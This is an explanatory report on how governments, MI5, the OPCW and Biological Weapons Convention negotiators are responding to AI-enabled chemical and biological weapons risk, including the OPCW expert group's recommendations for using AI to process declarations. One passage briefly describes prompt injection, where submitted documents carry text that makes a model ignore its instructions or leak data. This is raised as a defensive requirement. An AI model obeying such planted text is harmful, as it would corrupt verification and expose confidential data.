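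In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI could also help to enforce the ban on biological weapons. American delegates then urged other countries in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to join a US-led AI verification initiative, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) records that issues relating to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) featured prominently in many statements to the committee that autumn. Most of what the United States is known to have said about AI concerned its use against biological weapons.

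The *Annual Threat Assessment* that the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) completed in March is more reserved. In the chapter on AI, the agencies note its potential to "aid in weapons and systems design" but do not name chemical or biological weapons. Elsewhere they state that the threats from chemical and biological warfare capabilities "continue to grow", but they do not link this to AI. In the terrorism chapter, they say the most likely attack in the United States is one by a lone offender already living there. The recent cases they describe include a low-tech attack in which a teenager rammed a police car and tried to stab the officer.

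The agencies don't necessarily disagree with those who are more worried. Their assessment mainly covers threats over the next year, whereas Callahan was describing what would happen "as AI technologies advance". An agency can reasonably think that AI-assisted biological weapons are unlikely within a year and still want the government to prepare for them. Newspapers and politicians cause confusion when they quote a long-term warning as though it described a current plot.

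### Britain: the head of MI5

In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, said that the service had already caught terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance and to improve their methods of attack. He put biological weapons in a separate category, "not yet realised", but called them "the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight", as quoted in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He was concerned about AI's potential to "change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons".

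Answering questions afterwards, he described two dangers. The first was that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if the safeguards on AI models did not work as intended. He said many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons over the past 25 years but had found them hard to get. AI might give such people dangerous knowledge, he said, though this was "not yet manifest". The second danger was that AI "could generate novel pathogens not previously seen".

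His emphasis had shifted since the previous autumn, and he now placed a danger that had not materialised above several that had. According to Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 avertizează*, a Romanian report that relays CNN's coverage, he said in October 2025 that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets. He also warned against exaggeration and scaremongering, and said he was not predicting Hollywood scenarios.

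MI5 has also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre at its headquarters. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that McCallum wants the centre's assessments to "separate the bluster from the realities". The centre draws on the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Elbalad News, an Arabic-language site that relays Politico's account, adds that the centre is partly meant to stop departments from issuing conflicting assessments. Ministers will decide how to respond.

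A single assessment would make British policy more consistent, but it could also hide disagreement. Specialists disagree widely about how much a chatbot helps a novice. If the centre published one agreed judgement, outsiders would not learn how much the biologists and the terrorism analysts had disagreed before reaching it.

### China, Russia and the European Union

China's main demand is older than current AI. In an arms control policy paper of 27 November 2025, which CBW Events quotes, the government called for "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism" to reinforce the BWC. It also supports strengthening the treaty "in all its aspects". Such a protocol would revive the approach that states abandoned in 2001.

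It is hard to know how intrusive an inspection China would accept. A government risks little by calling for strict verification when it expects others to block the negotiations, and its commitment becomes clear only once there is a draft specifying who may enter which laboratory. The same caution applies to the American proposal for verification with AI, which also sounds ambitious and leaves the difficult details for later.

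Russia has also long called for a binding protocol. Its best-known recent complaint is about American-backed laboratory work in Ukraine, not software. Those allegations give Western governments another reason to wonder how a state might use a new right to demand inspections.

The European Union has long described verified compliance with the BWC as an aim, and in the meantime it funds practical support for the treaty. All 27 member states have joined both conventions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

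Chinese and American specialists agree on more than their governments' treaty positions suggest. INHR, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think-tank in Washington, run an unofficial dialogue on military AI. Retired generals and diplomats are among the participants, who come from 13 countries, including Russia and India. A working group on AI and biology first met in 2024 and met again in Geneva and Shanghai in 2025. It produced the 20 proposals in INHR and CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*.

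Many of these proposals would need little or no new international law. Governments would test capable models for dangerous biological abilities, require checks on DNA orders and name an official contact for other governments. They would also share information about threats and consider a way to give BWC members expert scientific support. The proposals focus on harms that could affect the whole world, which probably made agreement easier, because no government benefits from an uncontrolled epidemic.

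Fifteen organisations endorsed the text, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Their endorsement is some evidence that specialists in both countries can accept the same list. It is weak evidence of the governments' views, because the participants spoke for themselves and some may disagree with parts of the document. CNAS experts helped draft the text, but CNAS does not endorse documents as an institution.

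### Developing states and the fear of losing access

Many developing states worry that richer countries will use the risk as a reason to withhold technology. The dispute is much older than AI. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing countries, have long objected to export controls that they think conflict with Article X, the BWC's promise of peaceful exchange. They have often criticized the Australia Group on these grounds. In that group, supplier states coordinate controls on materials and equipment that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. Like China and Russia, the movement wants a binding protocol, but one that covers cooperation as well as compliance.

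This argument can now be made about AI too. A poorly funded laboratory has fewer specialists to ask, so it might gain a lot from a model that suggests experiments or designs a protein. The safeguards now under discussion could limit that use. Anthropic, for instance, already declines to sell Claude in some countries and thinks only vetted users should get the most advanced biological help. If other developers did the same, a few companies, most of them American, would decide which foreign scientists to trust. A virologist studying a local outbreak could lose access because of where her institute is or who funds it.

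There is also a real security argument for restricting access to AI models. Anthropic's cases included people who got around its regional restrictions, and a company has no good way of inspecting a laboratory abroad. The INHR and CNAS group suggested that governments consider limits on openly releasing certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data, but it also asked them to weigh public safety against the benefits of AI and the risk of suppressing innovation. The group's text does not specify who would do the weighing, which is likely to be the main objection for a government that already distrusts export controls.

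In December 2025, India hosted a conference in New Delhi titled "50 Years of BWC: Strengthening Biosecurity for the Global South". The title suggests a possible compromise. Training, laboratory equipment and disease surveillance make a country safer and also count as the cooperation promised in Article X. A state that receives this help has more reason to accept controls, although a supplier must still be willing to provide it.

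### Defensive research and the suspicion it causes

Armed forces want biological and chemical AI because they need sensors that recognise an agent quickly, drugs and vaccines that work against it, and forecasts of what an enemy might use. GUIDE, an American defence programme, uses AI and supercomputers to design antibodies against biological threats. By 2024, Callahan's office, which is civilian, had begun using AI to screen cargo, watch for outbreaks and detect dangerous materials. Both treaties allow this kind of protective work.

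Defensive research often begins with imagining an attack. Suppose a defence institute wants a vaccine to keep working as a virus changes. Its scientists might use a model to predict which changes would make the vaccine fail, and then improve the vaccine. The same predictions would help somebody planning an attack. The scientists can truthfully say their work is defensive, but a rival that learns only of a secret military project on vaccine-resistant viruses cannot confirm that.

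Planning against attacks creates a similar problem. Callahan's office combines information about threats, weaknesses and likely consequences to find gaps in America's defences. Any government has good reason to keep such a list secret, since an enemy could use it to choose a target, but the secrecy makes the work look worse to outsiders.

AI may deepen this suspicion because it moves part of the work from laboratories to computers. Satellite photographs can reveal a new high-security laboratory, and visitors can count its fermenters, the vessels in which microbes grow, but neither method shows what scientists are asking an AI model to design. A foreign intelligence service might then have to rely on stolen files, defectors or guesses about intent, and governments that fear being left behind tend to guess pessimistically.

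The Pentagon had paid for work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States described as disease surveillance and biosecurity. Russia presented the same funding as evidence of a weapons programme. Anthropic's case of the chikungunya grant looks rather similar, with the sides reversed. An American company was alarmed by work planned for a foreign military institute, which would presumably describe it as protective research. The quality of the evidence differs between the two cases, but in both, military funding alone could not establish what the research was for.

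Some institutions try to reduce the suspicion. Spiez Laboratory has given its staff a code of conduct on dual-use research, possibly the first of its kind at a Swiss public life-sciences institution. The INHR and CNAS group wants people who test AI models to use safe substitutes rather than make dangerous biological material just to check whether a model's design works. This is sensible for safety and would also leave fewer alarming projects for a rival to discover. But such codes and rules reassure only people who believe the institution follows them. The BWC's yearly reports on biodefence have the same weakness.

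### How much of this outsiders can check

Outsiders can partly check McCallum's warning, although MI5 published no case or test to support it. His claim that AI could spread dangerous knowledge fits Zhang's results, though Hong's laboratory trial gives a reason for caution. The AI-designed bacteriophages make his point about new pathogens more plausible but don't prove it. Outsiders can't check why he ranks biological weapons above every other misuse of AI. He may have secret intelligence, or he may think the worst outcome would be so terrible that it deserves the most weight even if it is unlikely.

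The American assessment is harder to test. The agencies say that chemical and biological warfare capabilities are growing, but the sentence gives no measure of the growth and does not name the countries concerned. They offer policymakers more information in a classified setting. This is reasonable, because revealing a source can get that person killed, but it leaves other governments and the public to decide how far to trust the agencies.

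Secret assessments of weapons programmes have both overstated and understated the threat, so neither blind trust nor automatic disbelief is justified. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological agents, but inspectors later found none. Western governments also underestimated the Soviet Union's enormous biological weapons programme for years. People outside government usually learn of such errors long afterwards.

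Officials who warn about the risk have interests of their own, as companies do. At the hearing where Callahan described the danger from AI, she also asked Congress to secure her office's future. The office had lost 24 federal employees in five months, about a tenth of its federal workforce, while it was uncertain whether it would continue to exist. McCallum presented his new centre in the same speech as his warning. These interests make the warnings weaker evidence than a test that somebody else can repeat. They don't make the warnings false, and an agency that takes a threat seriously would naturally ask for staff to deal with it.

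Agreement between governments is weaker evidence than it seems if they all rely on the same few sources, and the field is small. Filippa Lentzos helped to write the commentary on the toxic molecules and also wrote SIPRI's chapter on biological weapons. Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory helped to write both that commentary and the Swiss review of the conference where the molecules came up. Both are well qualified and their involvement is public, but the three documents do not come from three independent groups. Britain's AI Security Institute also contributes to MI5's new centre, so a future MI5 warning may partly repeat the institute's test results.

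Agencies could publish more without helping an attacker. MI5 could say how many of its investigations have involved someone asking an AI system about chemical or biological weapons, and whether the answers were useful, without naming a suspect, a substance or a method. It could also state how confident its analysts are and what would change their minds. Anthropic's report on its five cases described suspicious use in some detail while withholding the names and the science.

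## How has the chemical weapons organisation dealt with AI?

The OPCW has done much of its thinking about AI in public, while MI5 and the American intelligence agencies keep most of their reasoning secret. It held conferences, appointed a group of experts and in March 2026 published the group's 120-page report, *Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the report's 16 recommendations concern what the OPCW itself should learn, buy or build, because it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Its inspectors routinely visit chemical plants, but not the companies that sell chemistry software.

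### Conferences in Berlin and Rabat

In 2012, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board noted the growth of chemical databases. A 2018 report by the board included a separate section on AI and related subjects. In 2023, the board advised the OPCW to watch AI-assisted chemistry closely, for opportunities as well as risks.

The OPCW's work on AI sped up in 2024. That April the director-general, Fernando Arias, held a two-day meeting with ten outside experts. IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part, according to AiXist (2025), a civil society consortium on AI and existential risks. On 28 June, Arias gave the keynote at a German foreign ministry conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction. He called for a continuing discussion to ensure that AI strengthens arms control and does not undermine it. In July he told the Executive Council that he would set up a temporary working group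 on AI.

Morocco and the OPCW then held a global conference on AI and the CWC in Rabat from 22 to 24 October. The 190 participants came from governments, international bodies, non-governmental organisations, universities and the chemical industry. They represented 46 states parties, under a quarter of the membership, though all five of the OPCW's regional groups took part. In its account of the conference, the OPCW (2025) stressed that AI's benefits should reach every region and help developing countries carry out the treaty.

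The OPCW also started an AI Research Challenge, with British support, to find uses for AI in its own work. The projects should yield information on predicting the properties of chemicals and on chemical forensics, the study of samples for evidence. The working group called the challenge a first step in finding out how reliable computer-generated chemical data is.

### Who wrote the report and who paid for it

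The Temporary Working Group on AI had a one-year mandate from 1 January 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 states parties. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of OPCW slides by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, lists three members of the Scientific Advisory Board and 12 outsiders. Most were university researchers, but Google DeepMind, the consultancy Accenture, the company Chemical.AI and the Austrian armed forces each had an employee in the group. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of Accenture chaired it, and Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was vice-chair.

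The industry members had practical knowledge of the technology, but their employers had an interest in how closely it would be monitored. None of the 15 members worked for a campaigning organisation.

The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted one of its three main meetings. The first meeting was in The Hague from 9 to 11 April 2025, after an informal discussion in January (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). The second was from 24 to 26 June at a China-BRICS AI centre in Shanghai (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). BRICS is a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Mousannif chaired the third meeting, from 16 to 18 September at the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting*, 2025). Between meetings, the members talked online every two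 weeks.

The members also used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to combine their contributions on AI into draft text over several months, with human experts reviewing the work. They thought this gave a better result than people or software could have produced alone, but they offered no comparison to support that.

The group's advice goes to the Scientific Advisory Board, which considers it and makes recommendations to the director-general. The director-general responds in writing, and states parties can then use the advice and the response in their own discussions and decisions, though the process does not oblige them to act. Mousannif and Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, stress that the group took a purely scientific and technical view and left the politics to the director-general and the states.

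The group worked in four subgroups and sorted its recommendations under five headings:

| Heading | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | Keep assessing AI; follow automated laboratories and learn to evaluate them |
| Outreach and engagement | Work with AI developers, chemists, journals and other international bodies; keep a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software; draw up warning signs of misuse |
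| Verification activities | Use AI to process declarations; look for other uses in verification; evaluate AI models that detect and identify chemicals |
| Organisational readiness and training | Hire AI specialists; build a secure chatbot; train inspectors in simulations; study chemicals similar to known warfare agents |
| Capacity building | Train states parties; pair countries that have advanced AI skills with countries that are still acquiring them |

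### How automation could hide the usual signs

The subgroup on synthesis and automation looked at software that plans how to make a chemical. A user enters a target molecule, and the program works backwards to simpler starting materials, a method called retrosynthesis. This planning used to depend heavily on experience. Some companies now sell access with little or no check on the customer, and anyone can run the open-source programs on their own computer.

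The subgroup also studied cloud laboratories, which customers use remotely, and self-driving laboratories, in which AI chooses the next experiment based on the last result. The group cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering cloud laboratories.

Governments have traditionally looked for chemical weapons programmes by watching who buys certain chemicals and equipment. The OPCW group argued that purchases may show only part of the activity if somebody designs a molecule on a computer and orders the work from a remote laboratory. The laboratory buys the ingredients and handles the equipment for that person, and it may buy the same supplies for many honest customers. The evidence would then be in digital records of who logged in, what they asked for and how often they came back.

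The forecast is plausible, but the group describes no weapons programme that has worked this way. It cites a review of AI and synthetic biology for several of its statements about how the signs of misuse are changing, although its own subject was chemistry. It also found that automated laboratories are still mostly in advanced research settings. Somebody still has to handle the chemicals in a building that the police can search, and a cloud laboratory that keeps good records could leave more evidence than a private one.

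The group wants the OPCW to work with experts from the states parties on a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries and work on toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. The list would help national authorities know what to look for, but it would also produce many false alarms. Drug companies and protective laboratories study toxic molecules every day, so a warning sign is only a reason to ask questions.

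The records belong to the companies, and the OPCW has no general right to see them, so the group proposed that the OPCW rely on persuasion. It would keep an up-to-date list of software vendors, pay special attention to products that anyone can use without verification, and tell the companies about the treaty. Vendors could check users' identities, screen requests and test their models for dangerous abilities before release. These measures would do little about open-source software already downloaded, because vendors can't see how people use it.

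### Using AI to read declarations

The most concrete proposal came from the subgroup on data. It concerns states' declarations and would be useful even if AI does not add to the danger.

About 90 states parties submit these declarations, in any of the OPCW's six official languages. Nearly a third of them do not use the standard formats, and some send printed or handwritten documents. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff type the non-standard data in by hand, which is slow and leads to copying mistakes. The archives also hold unscanned paper documents and poor scans that are hard to search. As a result, the OPCW cannot easily compare information collected since 1997 across years or countries.

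Suppose a country sends a long declaration in Spanish, some of it handwritten. The software would turn the pages into machine-readable text and translate them into English. A person with professional command of both languages would check the translation, which matters because one compound can have several names. The software would then extract the important facts, such as the chemical, the quantity and the trading partner, and format them for a database. A reviewer could correct the entry and would have to approve it before it became part of the record. Staff could then search by meaning as well as by exact words, so they would still find a document if the country had used a different term.

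With the data in this form, software could look for anomalies. The OPCW group's example is a transfer discrepancy, where one country's declared exports of a scheduled chemical do not match its partner's declared imports. If the exporter reports 12 tonnes and the importer reports 9, the software can flag the difference. The cause might be a shipment that arrived after New Year, a typing mistake or a diversion to a weapons programme. The software can't determine which, and the group wants qualified staff to make the final decision on what a declaration contains, how to interpret it and what it means for verification.

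The subgroup borrowed much of this design from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which is developing similar tools for its own reports. Under one borrowed rule, the system must preserve every declaration exactly as the state submitted it. If a country writes 10 tonnes where it probably meant one, the system must keep the 10. A program that changed the figure without flagging it might introduce an error or remove an inconsistency that an inspector needed to see.

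A good part of the proposal deals with security, because declarations can contain confidential business information. The OPCW keeps sensitive data on computers with no connection to outside networks, and the AI system would have to run there too. The group also wants protection against prompt injection, in which someone gives a language model text that makes it ignore its instructions or reveal data. This risk is particularly important here because the documents would come from the governments that the system helps to check.

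The system would log when each declaration arrived, who checked the digitised version, who approved the extracted data and who opened the file later. If a figure was wrong, staff could tell whether the software or a person had made the mistake. States parties would also receive full information about how the OPCW used AI and what safeguards applied, because a government might otherwise dismiss an awkward finding as a computer error.

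To control errors, the group suggests testing the system on documents for which staff already know the right answers. A high enough error rate would trigger a systematic review, although the group does not propose a figure. It recommends starting with a small, closely supervised pilot and expanding only as confidence grows. Human reviewers may stop checking carefully after approving hundreds of correct entries. The group recognises the danger of relying too much on AI and wants staff to learn how these systems typically fail, but reviewers would also need enough time to check each entry properly.

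Better analysis of declarations would do little to uncover facilities and weapons that a state leaves out. For over 11 years the OPCW tried to resolve gaps and inconsistencies in what the Assad government had declared. In January 2026 its staff went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, as the OPCW (2026) told its Executive Council. The cylinders were gone, and officials of the new Syrian government said that somebody had removed them a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Comparing declarations could not have located them. But the OPCW's teams had collected more than 6,000 documents in Syria, and the authorities handed over another 34 boxes. Software that can read, translate and search these documents might save investigators a lot of time.

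The group also wants a secure chatbot that would run without an internet connection. It would translate and summarise documents and let inspectors quickly look up how a device or a chemical process works. Other possible uses include assessing risks before a mission and checking satellite images for access to a site.

### Identifying unfamiliar chemicals

The subgroup on prediction and data fusion considered how to identify a substance that inspectors don't recognise. Laboratories identify a chemical largely from its spectrum, a pattern of measurements characteristic of that chemical. Software usually compares the spectrum with a library of spectra from known chemicals, so it may find no match for a new one. Some AI models can predict the spectra of molecules that nobody has made, and adding these predictions would greatly enlarge the library. Other models suggest likely molecules from a measured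 spectrum.

In 2020, states added four entries to Schedule 1, the most restrictive list, and there is still little public information about how those chemicals behave. Such predictions of their properties could help OPCW inspectors choose the right detectors and protective clothing before anyone finds the chemicals in the field.

The OPCW group is optimistic about accuracy, citing a model that averaged 87% balanced accuracy across nine toxicity tests, while repeated animal tests agreed with one another 81% of the time. However, an average over 190,000 chemicals doesn't show how the model would perform on an unusual new poison. An identification that could lead to an accusation against a government also needs stronger support than a good average. The group therefore wants the designated laboratories to help check any model against reference standards.

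Data fusion means combining different measurements. If two sensors respond to different properties of a substance, a harmless chemical that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. The OPCW could put such sensors on drones or ground robots to keep its inspectors at a safe distance. An adversary might try to deceive the AI that interprets the readings, so the group calls for safeguards on the models and their training data.

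Another recommendation is that the OPCW explore using AI to study the chemicals most similar to known warfare agents, including how somebody might make them and how to detect them. Doing this before an attack would give defenders more time, but the results would also be useful to an attacker. The recommendation contains no rule about who may see the results, so the OPCW would need to set one before it starts.

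The subgroup on simulation and training, a less contentious subject, recommends virtual reality and similar tools for rehearsing inspections of chemical plants, abandoned sites or places too dangerous for an exercise. AI can change the scenario in response to the trainee's decisions. In one system from Vienna, simulated witnesses give wrong answers if the trainee questions them aggressively. However, headsets can make people sick, and they do not reproduce the heat, weight and fear of working in protective equipment. The group therefore wants inspectors to keep training with real chemical warfare agents.

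### Chemicals missing from the schedules

The CWC's routine checks depend on its schedules, which are lists of chemicals, and AI can propose molecules much faster than states can amend those lists. According to the OPCW group, thousands of chemicals related to known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. The group also warned that somebody might make a known agent from unlisted ingredients. It called such gaps "blind spots" in verification and suggested that the OPCW use AI to find them first.

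The general purpose criterion already legally covers these chemicals, but it is less useful to a customs officer inspecting an unfamiliar liquid. Officials, suppliers and screening software need something specific to look for, and they cannot tell the buyer's purpose from the label.

States could add more chemicals to the schedules, as they did in 2020, and AI predictions might help them choose which ones. But every new entry can create reporting duties for industry, and many AI-proposed molecules would be unstable, impossible to make or less toxic than predicted. Potential attackers can also learn from a published entry that experts take that chemical seriously. Some entries cover whole families of related chemicals instead of single ones, but a model can propose molecules outside those families.

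Much therefore depends on national law. Article VI of the CWC requires every state party to make sure that toxic chemicals and their precursors serve only permitted purposes, whether or not the chemicals are on a schedule. By early 2026, according to the OPCW, 131 of the 193 states parties had reported laws covering all the initial measures it looks for. Another 36 had laws covering some of them. The remaining 26 had no such law yet or had not supplied the information. A prosecutor in one of those 26 countries might have no specific chemical weapons offence to charge, however broad the treaty's definition is.

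In February 2025, experts meeting in Nairobi agreed on draft "Know Your Customer" guidelines for companies that sell chemicals, and other specialists reviewed them in December. The guidelines are mainly for smaller firms and for countries with limited resources. A seller who asks why a new customer wants a toxic chemical can spot a suspicious order even if the chemical is not on a schedule. This applies the idea behind the general purpose criterion to sales, though a buyer with a convincing cover story could still obtain the chemical.

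### How governments and civil society responded

Arias had promoted attention to AI for some time. He began his April 2025 address to the Scientific Advisory Board with the subject (session report, OPCW, 2025). In his June response to that session, he described AI as "redefining the boundaries of scientific discovery" and pointed to the 2024 Nobel Prizes in chemistry and physics (OPCW, 2025). Sabrina Dallafior succeeded him four months after the working group reported, so most of the decisions about its advice fall to her and the member states.

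CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* dates the report 3 March 2026 and lists a press release of 11 March in which OPCW called it a "landmark". The Executive Council was already meeting in The Hague by then. Arias had opened the session on 10 March by warning that the international disarmament framework was still under pressure, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

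At that session, the European Union (2026) welcomed the report on behalf of its members, and 13 other countries, including Norway and Ukraine, aligned themselves with the statement. The EU wanted every state party to take part in the next steps, with input from outside experts and civil society. The EU had helped to pay for the group, so its support was expected.

India (2026) was more reserved. It "took note" of the recommendations, which in diplomatic language falls short of endorsement, and asked states to consult each other on whether the recommendations would work in practice. It also stressed that the CWC's provisions on peaceful chemistry should apply without discrimination. India could easily support training and shared expertise on those grounds. It might have more doubts about a list of software vendors or warning signs for misuse if it thought companies would use them to justify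 refusing customers in developing countries.

To address unequal skills, the group proposed pairing countries that have advanced AI capabilities with less experienced ones. The OPCW has used such partnerships for chemical laboratories since the early 2000s. China and the OPCW had already held a four-day workshop on AI and chemical safety in Shanghai in June 2025. The workshop was aimed particularly at developing and transition economies and was, according to the OPCW, the organisation's first training programme dedicated to AI.

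Civil society organisations have no vote, but they can address statements to the states parties. These can keep a subject in front of diplomats, though a government has to take it up before anything changes. In its statement of late 2025, AiXist listed the Berlin and Rabat conferences, the working group and the research challenge among several "significant initiatives". Roul and Kiyaei, in *NGO Statement*, urged the states parties and the OPCW to take "proactive measures" against threats from AI, but accepted that AI could also improve verification and monitoring, a position close to the working group's.

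It is unclear whether the OPCW has formally adopted or funded any of the 16 recommendations since March 2026. The OPCW told the United Nations in 2026 that it had focused some of its training on AI and other new technologies, but this does not show that states have approved a declarations system or paid for new specialists.

Cost could become an obstacle. The group did not say what its proposals would cost, and the OPCW had adopted its 2026–2027 budget before the report came out. Keeping a list of vendors or holding workshops on warning signs would probably be cheap. A secure system for declarations would need software, computers, translators and engineers, and the group found that other organisations had invested substantially before their systems worked. Member states could fund the proposals by changing the 2027 budget or making voluntary contributions, perhaps beginning with the small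 pilot that the group proposed.

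## Where do the talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention stand?

The OPCW's director-general could appoint an expert group on AI and have its advice within 15 months. The BWC has no director-general and no scientific board, so its members must first agree unanimously on who should advise them and how. They have been negotiating this since 2023, as part of a much larger package that also covers verification, aid and the treaty's finances. By the end of August 2026 they had provisionally agreed on most of the text. They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, to settle the rest.

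### What the Working Group has to produce

The Ninth Review Conference created the Working Group in late 2022. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over that conference, said its main achievement was to break a deadlock that had lasted 21 years, since the talks on a binding protocol collapsed. The mandate, which the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces, asks for "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" on seven topics:

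- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for states that face a biological attack, under Article VII
- the treaty's organisation, institutions and finances

The conference also asked the group to recommend how to set up two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to support cooperation. It allotted 60 days of meetings over four years and urged the group to finish before the end of 2025.

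The Working Group can only make recommendations. It must adopt its report by consensus, and the report then goes to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, where a single objection could block it again.

The chair, Frederico Meyer, tracks progress by highlighting text in green if delegates have agreed it in a formal session and in yellow if they have agreed it only in informal consultations. Everything else has no highlighting. Square brackets mark proposals that some delegations don't accept. Even green text is provisional, because delegates approve it *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole document. If they don't, no state has to stand by anything it accepted.

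### From August 2025 to August 2026

Hoping to move faster, many members proposed in 2024 that a special conference be held in 2025 to adopt the two new bodies before the rest of the package. Russia blocked the plan that December with an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters rejected, as CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) recounts. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, set out their own interpretation in a working paper but could not overcome Russia's objection.

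Meyer circulated a "rolling text" of possible measures two weeks before the August 2025 session, and by October he had turned it into a draft final report. When delegates met again on 8 December, they had five days to go through a 29-page version. They had reached page 15 by the end of the fourth day, according to CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025). Meyer wanted one evening session to run until 11 p.m., but tiredness and computer trouble ended it at 9 p.m., as CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025) reports.

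When the session closed, delegates had reached the top of page 21, and about half the text was in green. The revised draft was four pages longer than the one they had started with. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, attributed part of the delay to Iran, which repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it (CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025)).

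The annual Meeting of States Parties opened the following Monday, 15 December. It was due to last three days but ended the day it opened. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) had set aside time for a general debate, an update from Meyer and statements by non-governmental organisations. According to UNODA's draft report of the meeting, the 119 delegations adopted the agenda but could not agree on the programme of work or the rules of procedure. They did agree on the dates of the 2026 sessions.

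That report does not name the state or states that objected. Russia is the most likely objector, because its objections to how observers take part prevented members from adopting the rules in 2023 and 2024. CBW Events blames those objections for reducing both meetings to formalities. But the official record does not establish that Russia objected again in 2025.

Members called an extra session for February 2026 to keep up momentum, using days taken from the August session. Meyer limited speakers to three minutes on any paragraph, with two more if somebody proposed new wording. He became visibly frustrated when Russia called the exercise a "first reading" of a text that delegates had been discussing for months. Guthrie writes in CBW Events that he nearly titled his last report from the session "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop".

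In August 2026 Meyer expected to begin by quickly turning yellow text green. One delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others then objected to more. He asked why governments sent people to informal consultations if they would not stand by the results. On the third day he split the open questions among small groups that met behind closed doors. This produced more agreement, but one-person delegations could not follow everything. The UN office circulated the latest draft, Rev.7, on 27 August.

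| Date | Share of the draft | Colours counted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half | Green |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60% | Green and yellow |
| 13 February 2026 | 75% | Green and yellow |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% | Green |
| 21 August 2026 | 93.5% | Green and yellow |

### What the draft would create

The cooperation mechanism is meant to help put Article X's promise of peaceful exchange into practice. In the October 2025 draft, a small Steering Group would draw up a programme of assistance, and an Advisory Group open to all states parties would approve it as a package. The Review Conference would supervise both groups. The draft also recommends a network of laboratories that could share training and expert advice, a second network for teaching biological security, and fellowships for scientists.

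A trust fund would pay for the mechanism. India reminded delegates in August that they had first discussed compulsory contributions and switched to voluntary ones in the hope of reaching consensus. Guthrie suggests judging the mechanism by whether it attracts new money, because otherwise it would only redirect aid that donors would have given anyway. He says delegates rarely asked how to design it to attract new money.

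The second new body, the scientific advisory mechanism, would review developments in science and technology and advise the states parties. Delegates have spent much of the negotiating time in 2026 on its design. They have tried to match its rules to those of the cooperation mechanism because some governments want the two to have equal weight in the package.

The draft provides for an open-ended working group on verification, meaning one that any state party can join. According to the BWC Working Group's October text, the new group would consider inspections, methods that need no visit, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate accusations, and whether the treaty needs its own organisation. It would also consider how new science might improve or undermine verification. Under the text, the group would meet for a tentative 20 days a year and report to the Eleventh Review Conference, which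 Meyer expects in 2032.

An agreement in December would therefore only start another negotiation, under the same consensus rule, on whether the treaty should have inspectors. Meyer told delegates in August that they might need to let the 2027 conference put some decisions into effect immediately, rather than wait for the following conference.

States approved a three-person Implementation Support Unit in 2006, and it has since gained one temporary post. The October draft would make that post permanent and add three more. Delegates agreed in February on the paragraph about expanding the unit, but they left the numbers blank until they know how much work the rest of the package will create.

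### Where AI comes into the negotiations

The main list of recommendations in the October 2025 draft, which covers all seven topics, refers to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI. States would watch these technologies, share what they learn, and take account of international rules when they design national measures against misuse. The draft also encourages them to do voluntary horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new risks. Delegates have revised the text many times since then.

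General wording has an advantage, since a list of today's AI systems would soon be out of date. The treaty's own prohibition has lasted because it is worded generally, and it binds states whether or not they think about AI. But a recommendation to be vigilant lets each government decide what deserves attention, so a state could follow all of that advice without ever asking an AI company a question.

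AI is more likely to enter the treaty's work through the advisory mechanism or the verification group. The advisory mechanism could study it, but under the February draft the Review Conference would first have to choose a broad theme that includes AI. The verification group could take it up as one of the scientific developments that affect its work. In August 2025, Guthrie used AI as his best example of why members need both a list of new technologies and somebody to work out their implications, many of which have yet to emerge.

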